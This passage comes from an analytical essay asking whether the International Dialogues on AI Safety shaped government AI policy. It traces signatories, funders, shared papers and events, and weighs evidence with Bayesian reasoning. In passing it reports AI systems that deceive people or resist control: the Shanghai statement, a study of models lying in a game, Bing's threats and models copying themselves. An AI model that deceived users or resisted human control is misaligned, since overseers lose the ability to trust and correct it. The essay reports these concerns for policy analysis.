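|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | All four | Chair of the international scientific report on AI safety |
| Zeng Yi | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Member of the UN's advisory body on AI |
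| Kwok-Yan Lam | Beijing, Venice | Head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Ong Chen Hui | Venice | Assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator |
| Karine Perset | Oxford | Acting head of the AI division at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries |
| Sebastian Hallensleben | Venice | Chair of the European committee drafting AI standards |
| Wei Kai | Shanghai | Head of the AI institute at CAICT, a research body under a Chinese ministry |
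| Hu Naying | Shanghai | Manager at the same institute; chairs a group on AI governance in an industry alliance |

Some of these posts are more recent than the signatures. Bengio is listed as chair of the scientific report beside his October 2023 signature, but governments commissioned that report at Bletchley Park, after he had signed. Zeng's entry for Ditchley Park lists only academic posts, and his UN post appears beside his later signatures. Fewer than eight may therefore have held office when they signed.

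A looser count would include more people. The lists give Xue Lan's university posts but omit his role as an adviser to China's State Council. Fu Ying, Mary Robinson and Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for AI, had all left office before they signed, but former officials often have contacts in government.

Eight out of 58 is a high number only if comparable experts hold fewer such posts. Governments and dialogue organisers both look for famous scientists and experienced policy people, and there are few of them, so any 58 senior experts on AI would probably include a few official advisers. A proper comparison would use equally prominent experts whom IDAIS never invited.

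Suppose that in 2026 CAICT publishes a standard requiring developers to test their models for deception. Wei Kai signed the Shanghai statement on deception in July 2025. He may have learned of the problem from the scientists there and taken it back to CAICT. Or his staff may already have been working on the test, and he could have influenced the statement by describing their work in Shanghai. He may also have read the experiments that spring and arrived already convinced. His signature is consistent with all three explanations. A CAICT draft from before the meeting would rule out the idea that he first heard of such tests there, and successive drafts of the scientists' statement might show whether the wording changed after he spoke.

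Hallensleben had a different kind of power, as chair of a committee whose standards companies will be able to use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A clause in one of those standards could matter a great deal, but the chair needs delegates from many countries to agree to it. Even if the Venice meeting persuaded him of something, he could have failed to get it into a standard.

Singapore's government held its own scientific exchanges on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute published the results of the second in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Lam, who heads the institute, had signed two IDAIS statements. The IDAIS meetings in Shanghai and London fell between the two exchanges. The London scientists wrote about misuse in April 2026, and a month later the experts in Singapore updated their research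 priorities, partly because misuse had grown. Because so many meetings happened so close together, the order of publication is almost useless as evidence of who influenced whom.

The overlap includes organisations as well as people. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose director Robert Trager signed three IDAIS statements, co-hosted the London meeting. In November 2025 it had also held a closed meeting in New Delhi, which India's technology ministry made an official preparatory event for the coming AI summit (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Carnegie India, a partner in the New Delhi meeting, is part of the Carnegie Endowment, whose president had signed the Venice statement. If a proposal from Venice had surfaced at the Indian summit, it could have come through either organisation without passing through IDAIS again.

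### Yoshua Bengio's double position

Bengio is the clearest example of the problem. He is a founder of IDAIS and also chairs the governments' scientific report, whose second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February. By July he was also co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to allAfrica.

Before a UN meeting in Geneva that month, Bengio spoke of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour". A year earlier, in Shanghai, he and 31 others had signed the IDAIS statement on deception. The same worry appears in the IDAIS statements a year before the UN's discussions, but Bengio could have taken it to Geneva even if nobody had met in Shanghai, because he had spent the intervening time chairing a review of the evidence.

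Bengio can take ideas he already holds to governments himself, so IDAIS is nearly redundant as a route for them. His reputation probably also explains why he holds both positions, since organisers who want a respected scientist to convene a dialogue and governments that want one to chair a report will both think of a Turing Award winner.

He may have learned from IDAIS which proposals senior Chinese scientists would sign, which he would have struggled to learn elsewhere. That knowledge is useful to the chair of a report with contributors from many countries. If he dropped or softened a passage because of an objection he had heard in Beijing, the dialogue changed the report, but a researcher looking for matching phrases would not notice.

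Ideas can also move from the report to the dialogue. The 2026 edition appeared two months before the London meeting, and its chair helped convene that meeting. A claim about AI and cyberattacks that appears in both texts may have started with the experts the governments had recruited.

### Who paid for IDAIS

The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to its organisers. Its published grants come from philanthropists, and the largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* describes two grants for the Forum's work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, on which grants to make, and Good Ventures lists the same two.

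Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has also funded IDAIS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* includes his grant, and the fund also lists his later grants to FAR.AI, where the Forum began. The third donor is the Packard Foundation, an older American foundation that gives to many causes. It lists its grants in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The largest single grant from these funders went to FAR.AI, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025).

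| Donor | Recipient and purpose | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Safe AI Forum, work on AI policy | $1,167,513 | Not given |
| Jaan Tallinn | IDAIS, general support | $500,000 | 2024 |
| Packard Foundation | IDAIS | $300,000 | 2025 |
| Packard Foundation | IDAIS, core support | $150,000 | 2026 |
| Good Ventures | FAR.AI, events and field-building over two years | $6,650,000 | April 2025 |
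| Jaan Tallinn | FAR.AI, general support | At least $200,000 | 2025 |
| Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz | FAR.AI, general support | At least $778,000 | 2026 |

The published grants to the Forum and IDAIS total about $2.1 million. Open Philanthropy gave 55 per cent of that and Tallinn 24 per cent, so most of the known money came from two donors with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

FAR.AI's millions do not belong in this total, because Good Ventures gave that grant for FAR.AI's own events and field-building, when the Forum was separating or had already separated from FAR.AI. The two organisations remain close, however. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that Gleave had joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity and that the teams would stay in contact.

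None of the dated grants came before the Ditchley Park meeting of October 2023, so they cannot explain what its participants wrote. Open Philanthropy's two undated grants might have come early enough, and FAR.AI, which housed the project in 2023, had its own donors. The case for a shared funder behind the Ditchley statement therefore depends on money whose date is unknown.

Chinese institutions also supported the series, providing both venues and signatories. The Beijing Academy of AI was a partner in the 2024 meeting, and its founding chairman, chairman and director all signed that year's statement. In Shanghai, five of the 32 signatories came from the two host institutes, one of which Yao heads. The Chinese state supports both the Academy and Shanghai AI Laboratory. If an IDAIS statement resembles a Chinese official text, the Chinese government is a more plausible shared funder than a foundation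 in California, because it employs many of the experts and issues the official text.

### The same donors and the advisers to governments

The donors behind IDAIS also funded people who work on official texts or try to influence them. In 2024, the same year he gave IDAIS a grant, Tallinn gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of advanced chips. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai the following year. If the Bureau had adopted a rule resembling that statement, an investigator would have found a shared donor and a shared expert, and that the donation came before the expert signed.

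The same funders also supported people who write standards. Open Philanthropy gave the AI Standards Lab, a small organisation, $200,000 to develop AI standards and frameworks for managing risk, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Standards Lab AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks*. Tallinn gave the Lab at least $228,000 in 2025. Hallensleben had signed the Venice statement while his committee was drafting European standards. These facts are worth investigating, but they do not connect the Lab's work to any clause the committee adopted, or to anything Hallensleben heard in Venice.

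Think tanks received larger sums. Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* lists grants of $828,049 to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and $1,461,194 to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. In 2025 Tallinn gave at least $60,000 to GovAI and at least $527,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London.

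The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a good test of how much such links mean, because two of its reviewers, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, shared a donor with its chair's own dialogue. But more than two dozen civil society groups reviewed the report, including the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and an Indian software industry association. Reviewers comment on other people's drafts, and the writers may ignore those comments. The Royal Society was also a reviewer, and according to Tsinghua AIR, the IDAIS scientists met in the Society's building two months after the report came out. This is not enough to infer that the Royal Society supplied the ideas in both the report and the IDAIS text.

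### How money could shape two texts at once

A donor can make two documents agree just by choosing whom to support. Suppose a dialogue could invite any of 100 experts, and 40 of them worry a lot about AI catastrophes. Twenty-four of those 40 want governments to register powerful models, but only six of the other 60 do. A random group of 20 would contain about six supporters of registration. If the donor pays only for people who worry about catastrophes, a group of 20 will contain about 12, a majority. The donor also pays a think tank to hire ten advisers from the same 40, and about six of them will recommend registration to the government. The dialogue's statement and the official text may now both call for registration, although nobody has changed their mind.

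Donors can also decide which subjects people study. Open Philanthropy once invited proposals for AI governance work in six subject areas it chose, and a researcher who needs a salary has a reason to pick one of them. The committee that approved Tallinn's grant to IDAIS goes further by approaching groups that seem to fit priorities written by Tallinn and his adviser Andrew Critch. It does not take applications, and it sometimes proposes the project itself.

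In 2024 the same committee approved at least $800,000 for prototypes of "flexible hardware-enabled governors", devices built into AI chips that could help one party check or limit how another uses them. That September the scientists in Venice called for research into verifying claims about AI safety. The donor's interest and the scientists' request are fairly similar, but anyone who wants an international agreement on AI needs a way to detect cheating, as Cold War arms controllers did. Tallinn's grant to IDAIS was also for general support, and the published record lists no topic for it.

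Access to officials also costs money, because someone has to arrange the second day of a meeting, when the scientists present their statement to officials, and pay for flights and hotels. The Safe AI Forum also does its own research on AI governance and advises other non-profits with similar aims. Its donors therefore support several routes to government, of which the dialogue is only the best known. If an idea reached a ministry through one of the non-profits the Forum advised, the organisers would deserve some credit even though the dialogue might not.

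### What a shared donor can prove

Critics of AI safety suspect that a few rich people have used their money to get their own fears into public policy. The usual reply is that donors support people who already agree with them. Bengio, for example, had already convened IDAIS and signed its first statement when Tallinn gave $4 million in 2024 to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded in Montreal, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. The gift therefore can't have given him the views in that statement.

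The reply is right about what Bengio believed, but critics can accept it and still think the money mattered. A donor can make one side of an argument more prominent without changing anyone's mind. Funding probably made little difference to how governments treated Bengio, who could get a minister's attention without a grant, but it may have mattered a lot to a 25-year-old analyst at a new think tank, whose job might not have existed without it.

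The donors are also hard to separate from the community they fund. The *Individual Signatories* list of the Global Call for AI Red Lines includes Luke Muehlhauser, who directed Open Philanthropy's programme on AI governance and policy. Gleave signed the same appeal, as did Tang Jie and Brian Tse, who have both signed IDAIS statements. If the donor's staff hold the same beliefs as the scientists, those beliefs may explain the grants as well as the statements. The grants are then one way the community pursues its aims, and a researcher who treated the donors and the community as separate common causes would count the same influence twice.

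A shared donor is also poor evidence of shared drafting, because large donors fund many different groups. The list that includes Tallinn's grant to IDAIS also includes $1 million for the Signal Foundation, which runs a messaging app, and $75,000 for a leading conference on fairness in AI. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more than 100 grants. Tallinn and Moskovitz together gave about $1.5 million to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and about $1 million to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to new technology. Officials who listened to both groups would get contradictory advice, even though the same two donors funded them.

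The donor has so many recipients that an investigator who starts there and looks for links to an official text will almost always find one, just as a long list of proposals will almost always contain one that a government later adopts. It would be more informative to start from the text, identify everyone who worked on a particular clause, and compare the share who had the donor's support with the share among experts who were not involved.

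Other donors might have provided the money instead. Open Philanthropy wrote that more than 20 other philanthropists worried about AI had asked to hear about its recommended grants, though each gave far less to the cause. The Packard Foundation did fund IDAIS, from its budgets for special initiatives and for democracy and rights. This suggests that by 2025 the series could attract money from beyond the usual donors, but by then it had three Turing Award winners and three published statements to show a new donor, which was more than it could offer in 2023.

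The best evidence about the effect of money would come from comparing researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost, to see whose proposals officials adopted. If the donor ranked its applicants, the two groups can be identified, and they should otherwise be much alike. That comparison would not work for Tallinn's grant to IDAIS, because the committee that approved it never invited applications and so had no losing applicants.

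### Companies as a rival source

AI companies have far more money than IDAIS and strong reasons to spend it on influencing policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about how the industry influences AI regulation in the United States. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, meaning that companies affect which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, and nine mentioned how companies manage the information that officials receive. Ten mentioned "academic capture", in which companies gain influence over researchers whom officials might otherwise trust as independent.

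These numbers show how many experts thought of each method, not how well any of them works. But academic capture would make a company a common cause, as donors might be. The company could pay for a professor's research and send lobbyists to the ministry, and its preferred idea could then appear in both the professor's joint statement and the ministry's plan.

The Safe AI Forum's refusal of corporate money protects IDAIS from only part of this, because companies can still send people. Five signatories of the first four statements worked for firms that build large AI models, two of them for Zhipu AI and one each for Anthropic, ByteDance and StepFun. Hendrycks appears in the lists as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI. These people may have told the other scientists useful things about how companies could make their models safer, but they may also have steered the group away from measures that would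 be expensive for companies.

Industry influence explains some matches better than others. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. If a dialogue and a government both recommend a voluntary test that the leading companies already carry out, industry influence is an obvious possible explanation. It is a much less likely explanation for the legal compact that the London scientists wanted, which could delay the release of a model. Even in that case, an investigator should check who supported the compact, since a large developer may accept a costly rule that would cost its smaller rivals more.

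## Shared reading lists and shared events

Two groups of experts with no members or donors in common can propose the same policy because they have read the same papers or seen the same news reports of an AI system misbehaving. Several papers on regulating powerful AI appeared in the months before the Ditchley Park meeting, and one of the meeting's organisers wrote down what he and his colleagues took from them.

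### A guide for organisers and its sources

On 31 October 2023, the day IDAIS released its first statement, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published a guide for people who run such dialogues. IAPS is one of the think tanks that Open Philanthropy has funded. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) gives advice on funding, guest lists and translators, much of it drawn from the Pugwash Conferences, and suggests policies for participants to discuss. Heide, who later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, was also the press contact for the Ditchley statement.

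The guide's main proposal had three parts. A developer would need a licence from a national regulator before training a highly capable model. To keep the licence, it would have to let outsiders test the model, and it could not release a model that failed. Governments would also track who owned large clusters of AI chips, so that a company with many chips but no licence would be inspected.

Guest and colleagues acknowledged their sources, writing that the plan resembled the proposals in two papers "co-authored by many of the leading figures" in the field.

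In the older of the two papers, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued that developers should find out whether a model is able to do great harm and whether it is inclined to. They listed nine dangerous abilities, including hacking, deception and helping to build weapons. They said developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it has enough of these abilities to do great harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. Worrying results could delay training or prevent release, and risky training runs might eventually need approval from a regulator or outside auditor.

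Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that voluntary measures would not be enough. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly to people who ignore the safeguards. Governments would therefore need safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that show them what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

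Seven people worked on both papers. The guide relied on other work by Yonadav Shavit and by Jess Whittlestone and her colleagues for the third part of its plan, tracking chips. Shavit co-wrote the second paper and Whittlestone co-wrote both, so all three parts came from much the same group of people.

That circle also held its own meetings, including a workshop on a draft of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some of the 24 people named on the paper attended, and the paper warns that not all of the 24 endorsed every claim in it. The workshop took place before the Ditchley Park meeting, so if a meeting deserves credit for the idea of registering powerful models, the workshop has the earlier claim.

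### The guide and the Ditchley statement

The guide's suggestions overlap with the statement's main proposals, though far from completely.

| Proposal | Guide for organisers | Ditchley statement |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Licence before training a highly capable model | Developers satisfy regulators during training and before release |
| Outside checks | Third parties test models before release | Independent audits of security and model safety |
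| Computing power | Track chips and large clusters | Monitor large data centres |
| Incidents | Improve the existing public database | Governments track incidents |
| Liability for harm | Increase it | Absent |
| Registration of models | Absent | Compulsory above a threshold, including open-source copies |
| Red lines with compulsory shutdown | Absent | Included |
| Share of research budgets for safety | Absent | At least one third |

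Of the statement's seven proposals in the table, four were also topics in the guide, and a fifth, registration, was in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The other two are the red lines, which have a longer history, and the demand for one third of research budgets.

The match on permission is closer in the statement's Chinese text than in its English text, so a researcher who compared only the English documents would underrate it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published both versions. In the English text, developers of the most advanced models "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines. In the Chinese text, they must prove this to obtain the regulator's approval, which is very nearly a licensing requirement.

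The guide came out after the meeting, so the participants cannot have read the published version beforehand. Heide may have taken its ideas to Ditchley Park, or he may have added ideas he heard there to the guide. But the sources for all three parts of the plan were available by July 2023, three months before the meeting, so the guide is better evidence of what one organiser had been reading than of what the meeting achieved.

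It also gives a fair account of what a dialogue could add to a reading list. The paper expresses the hope that dialogues would help create international networks of experts, or "epistemic communities", and cites Maas's work on nuclear arms control. It identifies two specific uses for a dialogue. Participants could find out whether Chinese experts agreed with those of the paper's suggestions that came from a survey of Western experts. They could also try to make the survey's measures, which were described in abstract terms, more concrete without losing the agreement.

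The Ditchley meeting did the first job reasonably well. Four people from Chinese institutions signed the statement, while neither of the two papers had an author at a Chinese institution. The meeting did less of the second job. For example, the signatories wanted registration for models "above a certain capability threshold" but did not name the threshold.

### What British officials had read

A reading list can be a common cause only if officials read it too. The British government prepared several papers for the Bletchley summit. According to Landi (2023) in *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*, it had released a discussion paper on the subject by 26 October, five days before IDAIS released its statement.

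The two texts contain many of the same warnings. The UK government's *Frontier AI* warns that users often get round the safeguards on AI models, that AI might help criminals design biological or chemical weapons, and that people might lose control of advanced systems. The Ditchley signatories warned of all three. Their statement had not been published when officials wrote *Frontier AI*, so the officials could not have copied it, although they could have heard about it. Bengio, who convened the Ditchley meeting that month, was on the panel of eight experts who commented on the officials' paper.

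Paul Christiano and Sara Hooker were also on the panel. Christiano, like Bengio, co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and Hooker co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. Three of the eight reviewers had therefore helped write one of the guide's two main sources.

The officials' own references give weaker support to the idea of a shared reading list, since they show only one of the two papers reaching the British government. Of the 279 notes in the officials' paper, one cites Shevlane and colleagues, in a section on the limits and hazards of testing, and none cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues. That omission is not very surprising, since the officials were describing risks and *Frontier AI Regulation* is mostly about rules.

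The definitions also differ. Anderljung and colleagues counted a model as "frontier AI" only if it might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and they deliberately avoided the term "general-purpose AI". British officials defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time, whether dangerous or not. The experts, the Ditchley signatories and the governments at Bletchley all used the phrase, but the officials had not simply copied the experts' meaning.

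People are easier to trace in the notes than these two papers. The officials named five of the 19 Ditchley signatories (Bengio, Russell, Hadfield, Gleave and Elizabeth Seger) when they cited work or public remarks. They also cited papers co-authored by at least two other signatories, whom they did not name. Most of the cited material had nothing to do with the dialogue. Gleave's entry, for example, is a 2019 paper on attacking AI systems that learn by trial and error.

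Officials had been talking to experts for months as well. GO-Science, the government's science office, did the research for an annex on future risks between April and September 2023 and thanked more than 50 experts. Another summit paper, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, combined ideas from research institutes, universities, companies and civil society groups, which had collaborated on it throughout. The government released it on 27 October, according to its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The scientists at Ditchley Park were therefore a small addition to the many experts already advising officials.

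### One third of the research budget

The Ditchley statement contains a specific number, which is better evidence of a connection than a general warning. Its signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research "in at least the same proportion".

The same fraction appears in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. The paper first came out in October 2023 as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, and *Science* published it in May 2024. The *Science* version calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

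Six of the paper's 25 authors had signed the Ditchley statement: Gillian Hadfield, Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and the four founders of IDAIS. Another author, Ashwin Acharya, worked at IAPS, the guide's publisher, when the paper was first submitted. The guide's web page, IAPS's *International AI Safety Dialogues*, links to the paper as the next item.

Six people belonged to both groups, and this overlap explains why both settled on one third in the same month better than the influence of one text on the other does. To establish which text had the fraction first, a researcher would need to compare the October version of the paper with dated drafts of the statement. The *Science* version came seven months later, so its fraction could have come from Ditchley Park. Even the earlier drafts would show only where the same six people first wrote the fraction down.

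Suppose that a government's plan requires companies to spend one third of their AI research budgets on safety. Officials choosing a share independently might have picked a tenth, a fifth or a quarter instead, so their chance of choosing a third might be one in 20. Officials copying either text would almost certainly write one third. If copying and independent choice had seemed equally likely beforehand, the match would raise the probability of copying to about 95 per cent. This would be strong evidence that the figure came from the community. But since the paper and the statement contain the same number, the match would not help to decide which one the officials had copied, and the dialogue's share of the credit would be as uncertain as before.

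Smaller differences in wording could help show whether an official text drew on the paper or the dialogue. The paper called for the money to cover "ethical use" as well as safety, and listed reducing bias in AI systems among the challenges. The Ditchley signatories mentioned only safety when they addressed companies, and specified non-profit research when they addressed governments. An official text that required one third for "safety and ethical use" would point to the paper, while one that also promised the same share to non-profit groups would point to the dialogue.

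The paper probably also influenced part of a later IDAIS statement. In *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues asked developers to present safety cases, a practice they said came from aviation, medical devices and defence software. The scientists in Venice asked for safety cases again that September. A government that adopted them in 2025 could have taken the idea from Venice, from *Science* or from its own aviation regulator.

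### What courses would hide

People also pick up ideas from courses, which leave fewer traces than papers. In the hypothetical example from Ahmed and colleagues, the student first encountered AI safety in a reading group. If she later joins a dialogue organiser and a classmate from the group joins a ministry, both may propose licences for training powerful models, and neither is likely to cite the reading group. The same idea can therefore reach two texts through a shared syllabus, even when they cite no common source.

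A course also narrows the choice of ideas. Hundreds of papers on AI policy may appear in a year, but a teacher can assign only a dozen or so. If courses in several countries copy one another's syllabuses, their students will mistake the same dozen papers for the whole field. This is Galton's problem again, because agreement among graduates of five such courses would be little better evidence than agreement among graduates of one.

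To judge how much courses matter, it would be more useful to ask the people who drafted the clause what they had studied, and to check that the idea was on the syllabus in the year they took the course, than to count total enrolment. Two drafters from a class of 15 could matter more than ten thousand graduates who had no part in drafting the clause.

Researchers still cite the 2023 papers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of companies' safety policies that appeared more than two years later, cites both *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Someone who joined a ministry in 2025 and read up on the subject could have learned the Ditchley proposals without hearing of Ditchley Park.

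### The same events

Events reach people who have read none of the papers. When Guest and colleagues explained why so many people had become worried about AI, they named the releases of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 a few months later, and the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened some users. They also named two public letters from 2023, including the one-sentence statement on extinction.

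British officials were reacting to the same things. They used ChatGPT as an example of frontier AI, described the improvement from its first version to GPT-4, and quoted the statement on extinction. They also cited a news report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre answers. The Bing episode therefore appeared in both an expert guide and an official text published within a week of each other, and either could have included it without drawing on the other.

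However, they drew different lessons from it. In the guide, Bing was one reason why people had begun to fear catastrophe. The officials cited it alongside two articles about the race between Microsoft and Google when discussing how competition can lead companies to take too little care. As Haas stressed, somebody has to interpret an event before it supports a policy. The shared news can explain why scientists and officials were both writing about AI in October 2023, but it explains less about what they recommended.

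Experiments are a more specific kind of event. The IDAIS scientists devoted their Shanghai statement of July 2025 to AI systems that deceive people or resist control. British officials had already written about deception in October 2023, citing a 2022 study in which AI models kept up coherent lies in a simple game and larger models lied more persuasively. Shevlane and colleagues had included deception in their list of dangerous abilities in May 2023. British officials therefore did not learn from the Shanghai statement that AI models can lie. The scientists may still have influenced governments that had paid less attention to the subject, or affected how urgently officials treated it.

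Governments have since commissioned their own source of information on such experiments, the international scientific report that Bengio chairs. The November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), lists Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among its senior advisers, so all four founders of IDAIS had a role in it. Britain's AI institute and Bengio's institute in Montreal jointly provided the staff. Officials who read the report would have learned of new results on deception from many of the same people who had met in Shanghai.

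An event can be a common cause only of texts that come after it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may help explain the proposal for a warning system that the US Treasury Secretary announced in September, but not the scientists' request for one in April. If the attack did prompt the proposal, its match with the scientists' request is partly luck, because they happened to ask shortly before governments got an obvious reason to want a warning system.

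The same attack could easily be a common cause of later texts. If the next IDAIS statement and a government's next plan both call for limits on AI agents in security tests, the scientists and officials may both have reached that view by reading about the Hugging Face attack. The organisers would then need to show that the officials chose a remedy they would not have found in the published investigations.

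### Why officials took some ideas and left others

The organisers of a dialogue can reasonably reply that a reading list shows which ideas were available to officials but does not explain why they chose some and ignored others, and that a dialogue might have affected the choice. In the survey behind the guide, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts about 50 safety measures for companies that hoped to build AI as capable as people, and 49 of the measures had majority support. No government was going to adopt all 49, so their availability does little to explain which ones officials chose.

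The summit adopted only some of the proposals. On 2 November, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement that models should be tested for harmful abilities before and after release, and that governments would take a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate them. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of this work. The agreement does not mention licences, registration, chip tracking or red lines. On funding, governments said only that they planned to invest in their own ability to test models, "depending on their circumstances", and did not mention the figure of one third.

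The idea in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* succeeded, while licences and registration failed. All three were on the shared reading list, so the list can explain where the successful idea came from but not why only that one succeeded.

One possible common cause is the companies. Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and all three companies took part in the session on 2 November, where they were asked to accept something their own researchers had recommended. But company researchers had also helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, which argued for licences, so having an author inside a company was not enough to get an idea adopted. Ease of adoption may have mattered more, since a government can begin testing models with a new institute and the companies' consent, while compulsory licences would generally need a law.

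The Ditchley dialogue is a less plausible explanation for the choice. The agreement omits the proposals that made the dialogue's statement unusual, such as red lines and the spending target, and the proposal that officials adopted had been in print since May. The dialogue's clearest contribution was to show that Chinese scientists supported these measures, but China was not among the governments listed as taking part in the session. If that support influenced either agreement, it was more likely the broader Bletchley Declaration, which China signed.

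This is a single summit that ended two days after the scientists published, and the dialogue may have had more effect on later choices. Researchers could test this using the 50 measures in Schuett's survey, which experts had judged before the Ditchley meeting. They could identify which measures the IDAIS scientists later took up, then count how many of those and how many of the others appeared in official texts over the following years. The comparison would be flawed because the survey covered Western experts and measures for companies. Researchers would also have to allow for the possibility that scientists and officials both preferred the measures that were easiest to carry out.

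## Testing for influence: red lines and human control of nuclear weapons

Suppose a foundation officer thinks there is a one in five chance that a dialogue changed a particular clause in an official text. Her odds are 1 to 4. For each new piece of evidence, she estimates how probable it would be if the dialogue had changed the clause, and how probable it would be if a common cause alone had produced the change. She divides the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio, then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying her odds by that ratio.

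Suppose both texts call for human control of AI. Officials influenced by the dialogue might write that 90 per cent of the time, and officials who had never heard of it 60 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so her odds become 1.5 to 4, a probability of 27 per cent.

Suppose the official text contains a feature that otherwise appears only in the dialogue's statement, such as an odd exemption for models less than six months old. She puts the probability of finding it there at 60 per cent if the dialogue influenced the officials, since they might still have dropped it, and at 2 per cent if it did not. The ratio is 30, so the odds of influence become 30 to 4 and the probability rises to 88 per cent.

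These numbers are invented, and the higher result depends on the words "nowhere else". If two of the scientists had put the same exemption in a paper, officials could have found it there, and its probability without the dialogue might be 40 per cent instead of 2. The ratio would then drop to 1.5, and her estimate would return to 27 per cent. The demand for one third of research budgets has the same weakness.

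She can multiply several ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two matching clauses that come from the same paper count for little more than one. A missing record counts only if somebody has looked for it, so her estimate should not change while a ministry's files stay closed. Suppose a full search of those files would turn up a memo crediting the scientists 50 per cent of the time if they had mattered, and 5 per cent of the time if they had not. Finding the memo would raise her estimate from 20 to 71 per cent, and an empty search would lower it to about 12 per cent.

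Five tests cover most of the evidence that people offer for or against a dialogue.

| Test | Evidence for influence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier appearance | Nobody held the idea before the dialogue | Somebody has nearly always proposed something similar |
| Exclusive wording | Officials use words found only in the dialogue's statement | Officials reword what they borrow |
| Timing | A draft changes after the meeting, in the direction the scientists wanted | Other people lobbied in the same weeks |
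| Contact or citation | The drafters met the scientists or cited them | Officials read and meet many people whose advice they ignore |
| Ignored ideas | Officials adopt the dialogue's unusual proposals as well as its popular ones | Costly proposals tend to fail whoever makes them |

### Red lines from Brussels to Shanghai

IDAIS promoted red lines more persistently than any other idea, which makes them a good subject for these tests. But the phrase is older than the series. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts who advised the European Commission on trustworthy AI, complained in *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group had removed the term "red lines" from its ethics guidelines.

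Most of the scientists' later list was also in print before they met. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous abilities a model might have, including deception, hacking, helping to acquire weapons and spreading copies of itself. These cover four of the five red lines that the scientists drew in Beijing ten months later.

Chinese diplomats had a version of the shutdown idea too. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023 that countries should regulate AI while "ensuring that mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements by Chinese officials and experts. Zeng Yi, who signed the Ditchley statement three months later, also briefed the Council, and *Global Times* published his remarks the day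 after Zhang spoke. If Zeng and Zhang held similar views, Zeng is a plausible common source for Zhang's speech and the Ditchley statement.

At Ditchley Park the scientists asked for "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system" (IDAIS, 2023). In Beijing they defined the lines and proposed ways to enforce them. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), governments would register large models and training runs, and a country would have access to global markets only if its rules passed an international audit.

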